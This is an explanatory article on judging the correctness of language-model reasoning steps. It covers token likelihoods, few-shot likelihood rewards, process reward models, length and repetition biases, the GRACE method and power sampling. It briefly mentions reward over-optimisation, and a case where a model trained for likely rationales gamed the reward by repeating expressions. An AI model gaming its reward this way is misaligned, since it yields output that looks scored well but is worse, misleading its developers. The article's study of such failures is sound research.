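# Judging whether reasoning steps are correct with language model likelihoods and few-shot reward models

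## Language models, written reasoning and the scoring of steps

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to solve harder problems by writing out their reasoning before they give an answer. This reasoning can be wrong even when it reads well or the final answer is right. Researchers therefore want to score each step, with high scores for sound steps and low scores for unsound ones. Having people score every step is slow and expensive, so most methods use a second model or run the same model again.

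The easiest way to score a reasoning step is to use the probability a language model assigns to its text, but this probability is only loosely related to correctness. One proposed correction is to put a few solved examples before the text when the model scores it. Other approaches ask a model directly whether each step is correct, or train a model specifically to grade steps. Comparing these approaches requires defining some terms and being clear about what a step's score is supposed to measure.

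### Probability, token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same model can also score a text that already exists: the program runs the model over it and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole sequence as the product of these:

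p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The bar means "given". Products of many numbers below one soon become too small to handle, so people usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum is the log-likelihood of the sequence. The likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to a text given what precedes it.

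Suppose a model has reached the line "13 − 8 = 5" and gives its five tokens the probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. The likelihood of the line is their product, about 0.80. Its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms, about −0.22. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so adding tokens cannot raise the sum. A passage of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a likelihood of only about 0.00003, even though every token in it is likely.

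### Question, rationale, answer

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, use three letters for the parts of a solved problem. X is the question, Z is the reasoning between question and answer, and Y is the answer. One of their arithmetic problems, with the working spelled out, looks like this:

- X: 9 + 4 − 8 = ?
- Z: 9 + 4 = 13, 13 − 8 = 5
- Y: The answer is 5.

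Z goes by the name of rationale, or chain of thought. Letters written side by side stand for texts joined end to end, so p(XZY) is the likelihood of the question, the rationale and the answer as one continuous text. It splits into parts:

log p(XZY) = log p(X) + log p(Z | X) + log p(Y | X, Z)

The term for X is the same for every rationale for this question, so it doesn't affect how rationales compare. The remaining terms are the likelihood of the reasoning after the question and the likelihood of the answer after the reasoning. A high value on either term can give a rationale a high total even when its value on the other is poor.

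A step is a unit of a rationale that a reader can judge on its own, given what comes before it. The boundary between steps is partly a convention. In the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note that a simple rule can set the boundary, such as a cut at every sentence or blank line, but that step size may then vary with the format a model learned in training. The rationale above has two steps if the cut falls at the comma and one if it falls at the line break. Scores per step from two studies may therefore refer to different amounts of reasoning.

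### Demonstrations in the prompt

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples, called demonstrations (D), followed by the new question. The demonstrations change the probability of every token that follows without changing the model's parameters. Lambert describes three to eight demonstrations as common. If the demonstrations include written reasoning, the model tends to write out its own reasoning too.

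Demonstrations can have a large effect on what a model writes. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-J, a small model with 6 billion parameters, on sums with three numbers like the one above, while a calculator filled in each intermediate result. Its accuracy was 10.2% with no demonstrations and 35.5% with twenty.

Demonstrations can be used to score text as well as to generate it. On multiple-choice tests, evaluators have long shown the model several answered questions and then compared the likelihoods of the candidate answers to a new question, without generating any text. The few-shot likelihood reward applies the same idea to a whole solution. It is p(XZY | D), the likelihood of the question X, rationale Z and answer Y given the demonstrations D.

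### Rewards and reward models

A reward is a numerical score for the quality of an output. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many outputs, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable. The reward is nearly always an imperfect measure of what developers want. If training optimises it too strongly, the reward keeps rising while the real quality falls, a failure known as over-optimisation. To limit this, developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

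When there is no exact rule for judging the quality of a text, developers train a reward model, a network that takes in text and outputs a score. There are two main kinds of reward model for reasoning.

An outcome reward model learns to score a complete solution, typically by predicting whether its final answer is right. Its training labels come from final answers alone, so it gets no direct training signal about a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer.

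A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step of a solution. Its training labels mark individual steps, for example as correct, neutral or incorrect.

A likelihood needs no such training, because any language model that exposes its token probabilities can provide one. A prompted judge, which is a general language model asked whether the steps are correct, also needs no such training.

### Four questions about a step

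"How good is this step?" can mean at least four things, and methods that look interchangeable often measure different ones.

The simplest score for a reasoning step is the probability a language model assigns to its text, given the question and the earlier steps. This probability can be high because the arithmetic is correct, but also because the phrasing is familiar or repetitive.

The answer-likelihood reward, p(Y | X, Z), measures how probable the right answer Y is given the question X and the reasoning Z. The scorer must already know Y to compute it. Lee and Hockenmaier describe a closely related measure, conditional V-information, which is the log-likelihood of the answer with the reasoning minus its log-likelihood without. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.5, the gain is log 5, or about 1.6. The subtraction removes credit for answers that the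 model could have guessed from the question alone.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. A correct step is therefore one that is true and follows from the question and the earlier steps. Its correctness does not depend on which model wrote it or which model will continue from it.

The success probability of a step is the chance that a given model, continuing from it, reaches the right final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, estimated it by having a model finish the solution eight times from each step and counting the right answers. This estimate depends on both the step and the model, so a stronger model can raise it even if the step stays the same. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical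 Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) studies this effect by starting models from reasoning that already contains an error, such as a flipped sign or a misapplied rule, and training them to recover.

A short, flawed solution to 9 + 4 − 8 shows how the four differ. It starts with the last two numbers and drops a minus sign, writing "4 − 8 = 4". It should then add 9 and 4, but it subtracts instead, writing "9 − 4 = 5". The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 5, is correct. The table gives invented but plausible scores for both lines from a weak model that often drops minus signs. The last row is the correct version of the first line, "4 − 8 = −4".

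| Step | Likelihood of the step | Likelihood of "5" if the model answers at once | Correct? | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 − 8 = 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | No | 0.40 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 (next line) | 0.30 | 0.97 | True as a sum, but does not follow | 0.99 |
| 4 − 8 = −4 (correct opening) | 0.03 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.95 |

Both openings are improbable as text, since few people would start with 4 − 8, but the false one is slightly more probable than the correct one because this model often drops minus signs. The false opening's success probability is well above zero, since some continuations restore the sign while others go on to 13. By the second line the right answer has already been written, so the answer likelihood and the success probability are both close to 1, and neither would reveal the faulty argument.

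The second line also shows why correctness is hard to judge after a mistake. The step "9 − 4 = 5" is true and even undoes the earlier mistake, but nothing before it justifies the subtraction. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids this problem by labelling the solution up to a given point, so that everything after the first error counts as erroneous. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise uses the position of the first erroneous step as the label. With such labels, scoring steps largely means finding the first mistake.

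The term "process reward model" obscures the difference between correctness and success probability. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that the literature uses the term for both, and chooses correctness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer is correct given everything so far. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes keeping "reward model" for a local judgement of the step and using "value model" for a forecast of long-term success. This is tidier, but usage has not settled.

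Both kinds of model usually output a number between 0 and 1. This number is a reliable estimate of the probability that a step is correct only if the scores are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the steps scored 0.8 are correct.

### How often right answers rest on wrong steps

Checking only the final answer, rather than the steps, misses errors that cancel, and these are not rare. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects cases from a small mathematical model. In one pattern, the model computes x = −5 when x is 5, but its answer is still right because the question asks only for |x|. In another, it simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which happens to leave the correct 1/4. The "miracle steps" of the title are sudden jumps to the right expression after confused working. Larger models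 reached right answers by unsound reasoning less often. On a set of 32 questions chosen because the small model's right answers to them had all been unsound, GPT-5 in its thinking mode reached 29 right answers, 4 of them by unsound reasoning, and o4-mini reached 25, 12 of them by unsound reasoning. Because the questions were selected this way, these figures overstate the usual rate.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for newer models without that selection. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. Any such rate depends on what counts as an error, and the definition here was fairly lenient. It excluded unsupported but plausible claims and missing proofs. Mang and colleagues object to unproven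 assumptions and missing derivations, so they would probably have found more errors.

### What step scores are for

Step scores can help a user choose the best of several solutions written by a model. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and ranked each by the product of its step scores, so one very low score could give an otherwise good solution a low rank. Step scores can also guide search, where a program scores partial solutions and abandons the weak ones early. For both uses, success probability may be more useful than correctness, because a step such as "9 + 4 = 4 + 9" is correct but makes no progress.

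The problem is harder in training, where a reward that depends only on the final answer gives full credit to solutions with miracle steps or errors that cancel out, and so does not discourage them. Step scores can withhold that credit, provided that they measure correctness and continue to do so as the model is trained to increase them.

The remaining use is checking reasoning that people cannot check in full. Sometimes the reasoning is itself the product, as in teaching. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that in software agents, which act through tools, a single wrong intermediate step can do damage downstream even if the final answer is right. Knowing the correct answer does not help much to find such errors. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight checking models the correct answer, the models caught far more errors in solutions with wrong answers but did no better on solutions with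 a right answer and a false step.

Their study also indicates how hard the checking is for people. Physicists had the resources to label only 174 of the 237 solutions. A separate set of labels came from a structured debate between two language models, and the two sets agreed in 79% of cases on whether a solution contained an error. When both sets identified a first false step, it was the same step only about half the time. The lead author then settled the disagreements by hand. Step correctness may be what oversight needs to measure, but the labels researchers use to evaluate any score for it are uncertain.

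## Why a wrong step can be more likely than a right one

Likelihood tracks correctness in some settings, and it would be a convenient substitute for human step labels if it did so reliably. But a wrong step can score higher than a correct one for several separate reasons, and correcting for one may not address the others.

### Training rewards prediction, not truth

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, uses a very large body of text to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. This average does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose "−3² =" appears on 100 pages of the training text, followed by "9" on 60 of them and by the correct "−9" on the other 40. The model then gets the lowest average on these pages by giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.6.

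Cleaner text would not remove the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on the errors of a model that has seen only true text, and their proof uses likelihood as a test of validity. They divide plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The test receives an even mixture of valid texts and randomly chosen errors, and it accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_test the share of texts that the test misjudges. Then:

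err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration and tends to be small after pretraining. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If judging birthday claims by likelihood gives the wrong answer for 30% of them, at least about 60% of the birthday claims a well-calibrated model writes must be wrong.

The inequality also implies that a model that rarely errs must have likelihoods that separate valid texts from random errors fairly well. This is less useful for judging reasoning, because the errors in a rationale are not random: some model assigned them enough probability to generate them.

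The argument is strongest for arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier analysis, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. The argument therefore explains false premises in reasoning steps better than it explains wrong sums. Models can still fail on systematic questions if they have learned the pattern badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1.

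*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes an earlier finding that when models judge whether a conclusion follows from a premise, their answers may depend on whether the conclusion appeared in the training text rather than on the premise. A step with a familiar conclusion could score well for the same reason, even if nothing before it supports that conclusion.

### A slip may change only one token

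Suppose a model gives the final token of "13 − 8 = 5" a probability of 0.97, and would give "6" a probability of 0.02 in its place. Writing "6" instead lowers the rationale's log-likelihood by 3.9. Opening a sentence with "Hence", at a probability of 0.01, instead of "So", at 0.5, lowers it by the same amount. A wrong digit and an unusual opening word can therefore have the same effect on the total, and a rationale of 200 tokens has many places where the wording could have been different.

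The likelihood penalty for an error is also smallest on hard calculations, where a check would be most useful. The model may give the right digit a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.3, in which case the wrong digit lowers the log-likelihood by only about 0.3 nats compared with the right one. The text that follows need not add to the penalty, because "The answer is 6" is a very likely continuation of "13 − 8 = 6".

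Averaging over tokens makes a single error even harder to see. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that copy strings of zeros and ones. It uses log-perplexity, the average log-likelihood per token with its sign reversed, so low values mean likely text. The paper proves that if a model of a common type copies some endless string with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. For example, if the model gives the one bit it gets wrong a probability of 0.001, that bit contributes 6.9 to the sum, which adds 0.69 to the average over 10 bits but only 0.007 over 1,000 bits.

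They then compared a string of zeros with a string of zeros that ends in a single 1, using a small model of their own and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. As the strings grew, the model's predictions for the two became almost the same. Its chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the line too early. A long solution with one wrong sign likewise differs from the correct one in a single symbol, though copying bits is very different from mathematical reasoning.

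### Short texts win on the total, wordy ones on the average

Extra tokens cannot raise a text's total likelihood, so the total favours short texts. A correct solution of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a likelihood of 0.36. A wrong guess of 5 tokens, each with probability 0.85, has a higher likelihood of 0.44, even though each of its tokens is less probable. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns of the same effect in multiple-choice tests, where the shortest option may often have the highest total.

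Machine translation gives an extreme example. Translation programs typically use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each position. A wider search finds more likely translations, so it should improve the output if likelihood measures quality. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the search of a Russian–English system from 10 partial translations to 1,000. BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. The outputs shrank to less than a third of the correct length, and 37.3% were empty. In one of their examples, the empty translation had a log-likelihood of −10.1, so any non-empty translation with a lower total would rank below it.

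The usual correction is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. This worked well for translation. At the widest search, it brought the score back up to 25.3, and a fixed bonus for each word brought it to 25.7. Dividing by the number of tokens also puts the correct solution first in the example with the guess, at −0.05 per token against −0.16.

Dividing a solution's log-probability by its length in tokens creates a preference for longer reasoning steps. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had four models write 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematical problems. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, then scored the solutions to select the best ones as training data. Selecting by average log-probability consistently favored solutions with longer steps. The researchers attribute this to the first token of each step, which is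 improbable because the reasoning can branch in many directions there. A longer step has more predictable tokens to average with that first one, which raises the score.

Two examples show how the choice of score reverses the ranking. The step "But again, only some cases are covered" has 8 tokens and an average log-probability of −2.15. A rambling 67-token step that also starts with "But again" averages −0.41. The long step scores much higher on average log-probability, but the short step scores higher on total log-probability (about −17 versus −27), and neither ranking shows which step is correct.

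Wang and colleagues tried leaving out the first token of each step, and also tried estimating that token's influence by regression and subtracting it. Models trained on the data selected in these two ways were about 6% and 9% more accurate on average than with the best earlier method of this type. These gains are evidence that the preference for long steps hurts the selection of training data, but they don't show whether the corrected scores identify wrong steps.

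Tokens with a probability close to 1 also distort the average, because they raise it without adding information. *LBR* (2026), a paper on product recommendation systems, criticizes dividing by length for treating all tokens as equally informative. Five tokens at probability 0.5 have an average log-probability of −0.69, but adding 20 predictable tokens at 0.99 raises the average to −0.15.

A token's position also affects its probability. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025), average log-probabilities rose by roughly 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth, which favours long answers. A response's first tokens were also unusually probable, since models have learned stock phrases such as "To solve this problem". This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the first tokens of steps are improbable, because only the start of the response tends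 to be a stock phrase, and later steps can begin in many ways.

### Repetition is cheap

Language models often assign high probability to repeated text. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a model continue passages by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The bias also appeared in single predictions, where the model's top choice for the next token had occurred in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token. They attribute much of the repetition to likelihood training itself, because it decreased when they added a training term that lowers the probability of unwanted repeats.

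Repeating a sentence also makes a language model more likely to repeat it again. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that one earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, and that further copies raised the probabilities more until they levelled off. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that repeating "Answer is A" in the input to LLaMA-7B raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Even sentences of random tokens became likely after ten copies, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

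Favoring words that have already appeared helps a model predict text. Yan and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. But this tendency makes likelihood a worse score for reasoning, because a wrong result that a rationale has stated three times becomes very likely to be stated a fourth time, even if nothing supports it.

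Suppose a new five-token line has a log-likelihood of −1.5, and repeating it twice adds −0.3 and then −0.05 to the total. Each repeat lowers the total, but by much less than a new step at −1.5 would. The average rises from −0.30 to −0.12 per token, although the repeats add nothing to the reasoning. A model trained to produce likely rationales can exploit this, as one did in an arithmetic experiment by repeating expressions.

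Newer reasoning models still get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from a high-school mathematics competition and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, where the most probable token is nearly always chosen, 76% of responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped, compared with 37% from a model of the same family with 32 billion. Most models also looped more often on harder problems.

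Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation for looping that also covers wrong steps in general. Imagine n kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step, and one easy action that is always available, such as restating a known fact. In the training text, the writer takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and the easy action with probability p. If the model cannot tell the situations apart, its best prediction divides 1 − p evenly among the n candidate steps. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each candidate gets 0.14 and the easy action keeps its 0.3. The easy action is therefore the model's most likely next step, even though the writer takes the correct step 70% of the time. Small networks that Pipis and colleagues trained on a path-finding task with these proportions got stuck in loops at low temperature.

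### Correct steps share their probability

A likelihood is the probability of a particular string, but a step's correctness depends on its meaning, which several strings can share. For example, "13 − 8 = 5", "Subtracting 8 leaves 5" and "So we have 5 left" may all express the same correct step. Suppose each has a probability of 0.1, and a wrong step has only one natural wording, with a probability of 0.2. The wrong step is then more likely than any one of the correct wordings, even though their total probability is 0.3.

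Holtzman, West and colleagues described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, so an unsuitable option such as "puddle" can score higher than the right one. Small changes in wording can also change the probability a lot. As an explanation of why a bar closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16, while a version with "3:30AM" had about −20, which makes it roughly 55 times less likely.

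The correction divides the probability of an option after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:", so an option is no longer scored lower just because it is rare everywhere. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 61.0% with raw likelihood to 66.7% on one set of common-sense questions, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions. A test of the explanation reversed the causes and effects in one dataset, so that every option had to predict the same text. With only one wording to score, raw likelihood did about as well as the corrected score did on the original questions.

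The correction sometimes made results worse. On a dataset where the task is to continue a passage, the largest model scored 77.2% with the average log-likelihood but only 53.5% with the correction. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the wrong endings in this dataset are strange even without the passage, so dividing by their general probability discards a useful signal.

Later work found that competition between wordings matters less once the prompt shows which wordings are allowed. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, derived a limit on its effect. If two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45 and still lose. When the prompt listed the options and included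 two solved examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of predictions by models trained to follow instructions.

A free-form reasoning step has no list of options to put in the prompt. It can be worded in too many ways to add up all their probabilities, and usually no single wording is probable enough for this limit to rule out a reversal. Demonstrations may still narrow the range of wordings by establishing a format, but concentrating probability on the expected wordings does not by itself favour the correct one. Some of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested became less accurate when the prompt listed the options, even though they assigned those options more probability.

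### GRACE: likelihood combined with a judgement of correctness

Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) give an early example of this problem in *GRACE*. They prompted LLaMA-13B with worked demonstrations, a question from GSM8K (a collection of grade-school word problems) and the correct beginning of a solution, then ranked several possible next steps by average token probability. The wrong steps ranked above the correct one, which had a much lower probability. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a model can assign wrong steps a higher probability even when the prompt includes worked demonstrations.

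Their remedy keeps the likelihood and multiplies it by a second quantity. Let q be the question, r the steps so far, which they assume to be correct, and s a candidate for the next step. Let c stand for "s is correct". The goal is to draw steps from p(s | c, q, r), the distribution of next steps given that the step is correct. Bayes' rule gives:

p(s | c, q, r) = p(s | q, r) · p(c | s, q, r) / p(c | q, r)

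The denominator does not depend on s, so it is the same for all candidates and cannot affect their ranking. Using the language model's distribution p_LM for the first factor leaves:

p(s | c, q, r) ∝ p_LM(s | q, r) · p(c | s, q, r)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the probability that the model writes this step at this point, which reflects what it has learned about how solutions proceed. The second is the probability that the step is correct once it is on the page. With invented numbers for three candidates after "9 + 4 = 13":

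| Candidate step | Likelihood | Chance of being correct | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 + 8 = 21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 13 − 8 = 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| 13 = 13 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Picking the step with the highest likelihood would give the wrong operation, and picking the one with the highest correctness score would give the statement in the last row, which is true but trivial. Picking the step with the highest product of the two scores gives one that is both correct and a sensible way to continue.

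The second factor is unknown, so Khalifa and colleagues trained a separate network, the discriminator D, to approximate it. Training D requires examples of right and wrong steps. To get these without annotators, they sampled roughly 100,000 solutions per task from a language model and kept only those with a wrong final answer, since each must contain an error. To find the error, they aligned each solution with a reference solution, using an algorithm that matches two sequences with the lowest total penalty and allows gaps. The penalty for matching two steps depends on how much they differ in meaning, as measured by a network that turns sentences into vectors.

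The program then goes through the matched solutions from the start. If the sampled solution lacks a reference step, the program adds that step to the correct steps so far and continues. If both solutions have a step, it compares the values after the equals signs and counts the sampled step as correct if they match. If they differ, it produces a training pair, with the reference step as the right continuation and the sampled step as the wrong one, and stops. A sampled step with no counterpart in the reference also counts as wrong. For a sampled solution "9 + 4 = 13, 13 − 8 = 6", the first step passes, and the second is paired with "13 − 8 = 5" as the wrong continuation.

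These labels are easy to produce but imprecise. A solution can validly start with "4 − 8 = −4", but this step does not match the reference, so the program would label it wrong if the solution later failed. The program would also accept a step that gets the right number by bad reasoning.

**The margin loss.** For each pair, let s⁺ be the right step and s⁻ the wrong one. Training minimises

max(0, ζ − [D(q, r, s⁺) − D(q, r, s⁻)])

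with the margin ζ set to 1. If the right step scores 0.8 and the wrong one −0.4, the gap of 1.2 exceeds the margin and the loss is zero. With scores of 0.3 and 0.1 the loss is 0.8, and training pushes the two apart. On held-out GSM8K questions, a discriminator with this loss led to 38.2% right answers. One that learned to label each step "correct" or "incorrect" separately led to only 16.8%. The price is that D learns to rank steps, and nothing in the loss makes exp(D), which the method uses in place of p(c | s, q, r), match an actual frequency of correct steps.

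**Guided decoding.** To solve a new problem, the program samples a set of candidate next steps, 20 of them in the main GSM8K experiment, and scores each one:

(1 − β) · log p_LM(s | q, r) + β · D(q, r, s)

The method appends the best candidate and repeats until it reaches an answer. The weight β sets how much D counts relative to likelihood. At 0.5, candidates are ranked by likelihood times exp(D), and at 0 only likelihood counts. Khalifa and colleagues used 0.7 for this experiment. Since D lies between −1 and 1, it could then overturn a likelihood advantage of up to about a hundredfold. Accuracy rose as β increased from 0 but fell when β became too large, which fits the idea that both factors are needed.

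The main results are for FLAN-T5-Large, a 778-million-parameter model, further trained on each task. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on GSM8K and two other sets of word problems.

| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | MathQA-Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 26.9 | 54.5 | 76.5 |
| Likeliest of the sampled steps (β = 0) | 27.5 | 53.1 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 34.3 | 66.2 | 84.1 |
| Majority vote over 40 ordinary solutions | 33.3 | 61.8 | 78.9 |

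The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because both methods choose among sampled steps and differ only in whether they use the discriminator. On GSM8K, the discriminator adds 6.8 percentage points. Choosing the most likely step is barely better than greedy decoding on GSM8K and much worse on MathQA-Gain. A calculator computed the results of operations, so the remaining errors were probably more often in the choice of operation than in the arithmetic.

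The steps themselves improved somewhat. On 200 GSM8K questions that greedy decoding and GRACE both answered correctly, a human annotator found a major mistake in 9% of the greedy solutions and 5% of the GRACE solutions, a difference of only eight solutions. GRACE also needs reference solutions for training, and it cannot choose a correct step if none of the candidates is correct.

These are old and small models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model ranks a wrong step first. The experiments also included LLaMA-7B with six worked examples in the prompt and no further training. It answered 12.9% of GSM8K questions correctly with greedy decoding, 12.5% when the program chose the most likely step, and 16.2% with GRACE.

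## Where likelihood does track correctness

On many mathematics problems, correct reasoning is more likely than wrong reasoning, and models that write more likely solutions get more of them right, although wrong reasoning can also be the more likely of the two. The clearest evidence comes from power sampling, which generates text using only the model's own probabilities.

### Power sampling

Normally a language model writes a response y to a question x with probability p(y | x). In the method of Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a program instead draws whole responses in proportion to that probability raised to a power α:

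π_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′ | x)^α

With α = 1, this is ordinary sampling. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely. As α grows without limit, only the most likely response remains.

Lowering the temperature is similar, but it sharpens each choice of token without regard to what can follow. It raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α, rescales the results to sum to one, and then picks a token. It can therefore favor a first token that is probable only because many different continuations start with it, each of them unlikely.

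Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate this with an imaginary model that answers "what is 2 + 2?". It starts with PLAN with probability 0.4 and with GUESS with probability 0.6. After PLAN it always calculates, and then answers 4 with probability 0.95. After GUESS it answers 4 with probability 0.55. Otherwise it answers 5. With α = 4, the two methods give very different results:

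| Response | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN, calculate, 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| PLAN, calculate, 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GUESS, 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GUESS, 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Total for the right answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Low temperature makes GUESS even more common because it is the more likely first token. Power sampling favours PLAN because nearly all of PLAN's probability is on one response, while GUESS's is split between two.

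The example depends on the most likely response being correct. If the model answered 5 after GUESS with probability 0.9, the most likely response would be "GUESS, 5", at 0.54. Power sampling would then cut the chance of a correct answer from 0.44 to 0.20.

The sum over all possible responses is too large to compute, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program repeatedly picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours likelier text. On a typical mathematics problem, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues' version, which tries several continuations at each point and estimates how likely the text after each one would be, is up to about ten times faster.

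### How much accuracy likelihood buys

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. Ji and colleagues report the following percentages of right answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning:

| Method | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 |
| Likeliest of 32 responses | 68.4 |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | 74.8 |
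| Power sampling (Ji and colleagues) | 75.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 |
| Majority vote over 16 responses | 78.9 |

The reinforcement learning row is for a copy of the model trained with GRPO, a common algorithm, on problems from the same collection. Karan and Du's power sampling scored within four points of this copy without any reward for right answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks outside that training, power sampling scored 57.3% and the trained copy 53.7%.

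These are large gains, but most of the improvement over ordinary sampling comes from lowering the temperature, which alone adds 19 points. Majority voting, which ignores likelihood and counts only final answers, does best in this table. With the more general model Qwen2.5-7B, voting scored 67.0% and Ji and colleagues' power sampling scored 70.8%.

Always choosing the most likely text is not the best policy. Choosing the likeliest of 32 responses gave fewer correct answers than power sampling did. Karan and Du note that directly optimising likelihood may not be best for reasoning, and their accuracy was highest at an intermediate value, α = 4. Ji and colleagues found that α = 8 did worse than 4 or 5.

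A theorem by Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, explains why. For one fixed question, let P be the probability that power sampling gives a right answer. Let δ be the average log-likelihood of the right responses minus that of the wrong ones, with the averages taken over responses drawn by power sampling at the current α. Then:

dP/dα = P · (1 − P) · δ

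In the 2 + 2 example at α = 1, the right responses have an average log-likelihood of −1.03 and the wrong ones −1.49, so δ is 0.46. P is 0.71, which gives a slope of about 0.09, so a small increase in α raises P, though it would lower P if δ were negative. As α grows, δ approaches the log-likelihood of the most likely right response minus that of the most likely wrong one. Maximising likelihood therefore works only for questions where the most likely response is right.

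Questions differ a lot in this respect, even within MATH500. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of α on 20 of its problems. Accuracy on one problem was highest at α = 16, while on another all the answers were already right at α = 2. The best single value for all 20 was 2, but accuracy was 13 percentage points lower on average than with the best value for each problem.

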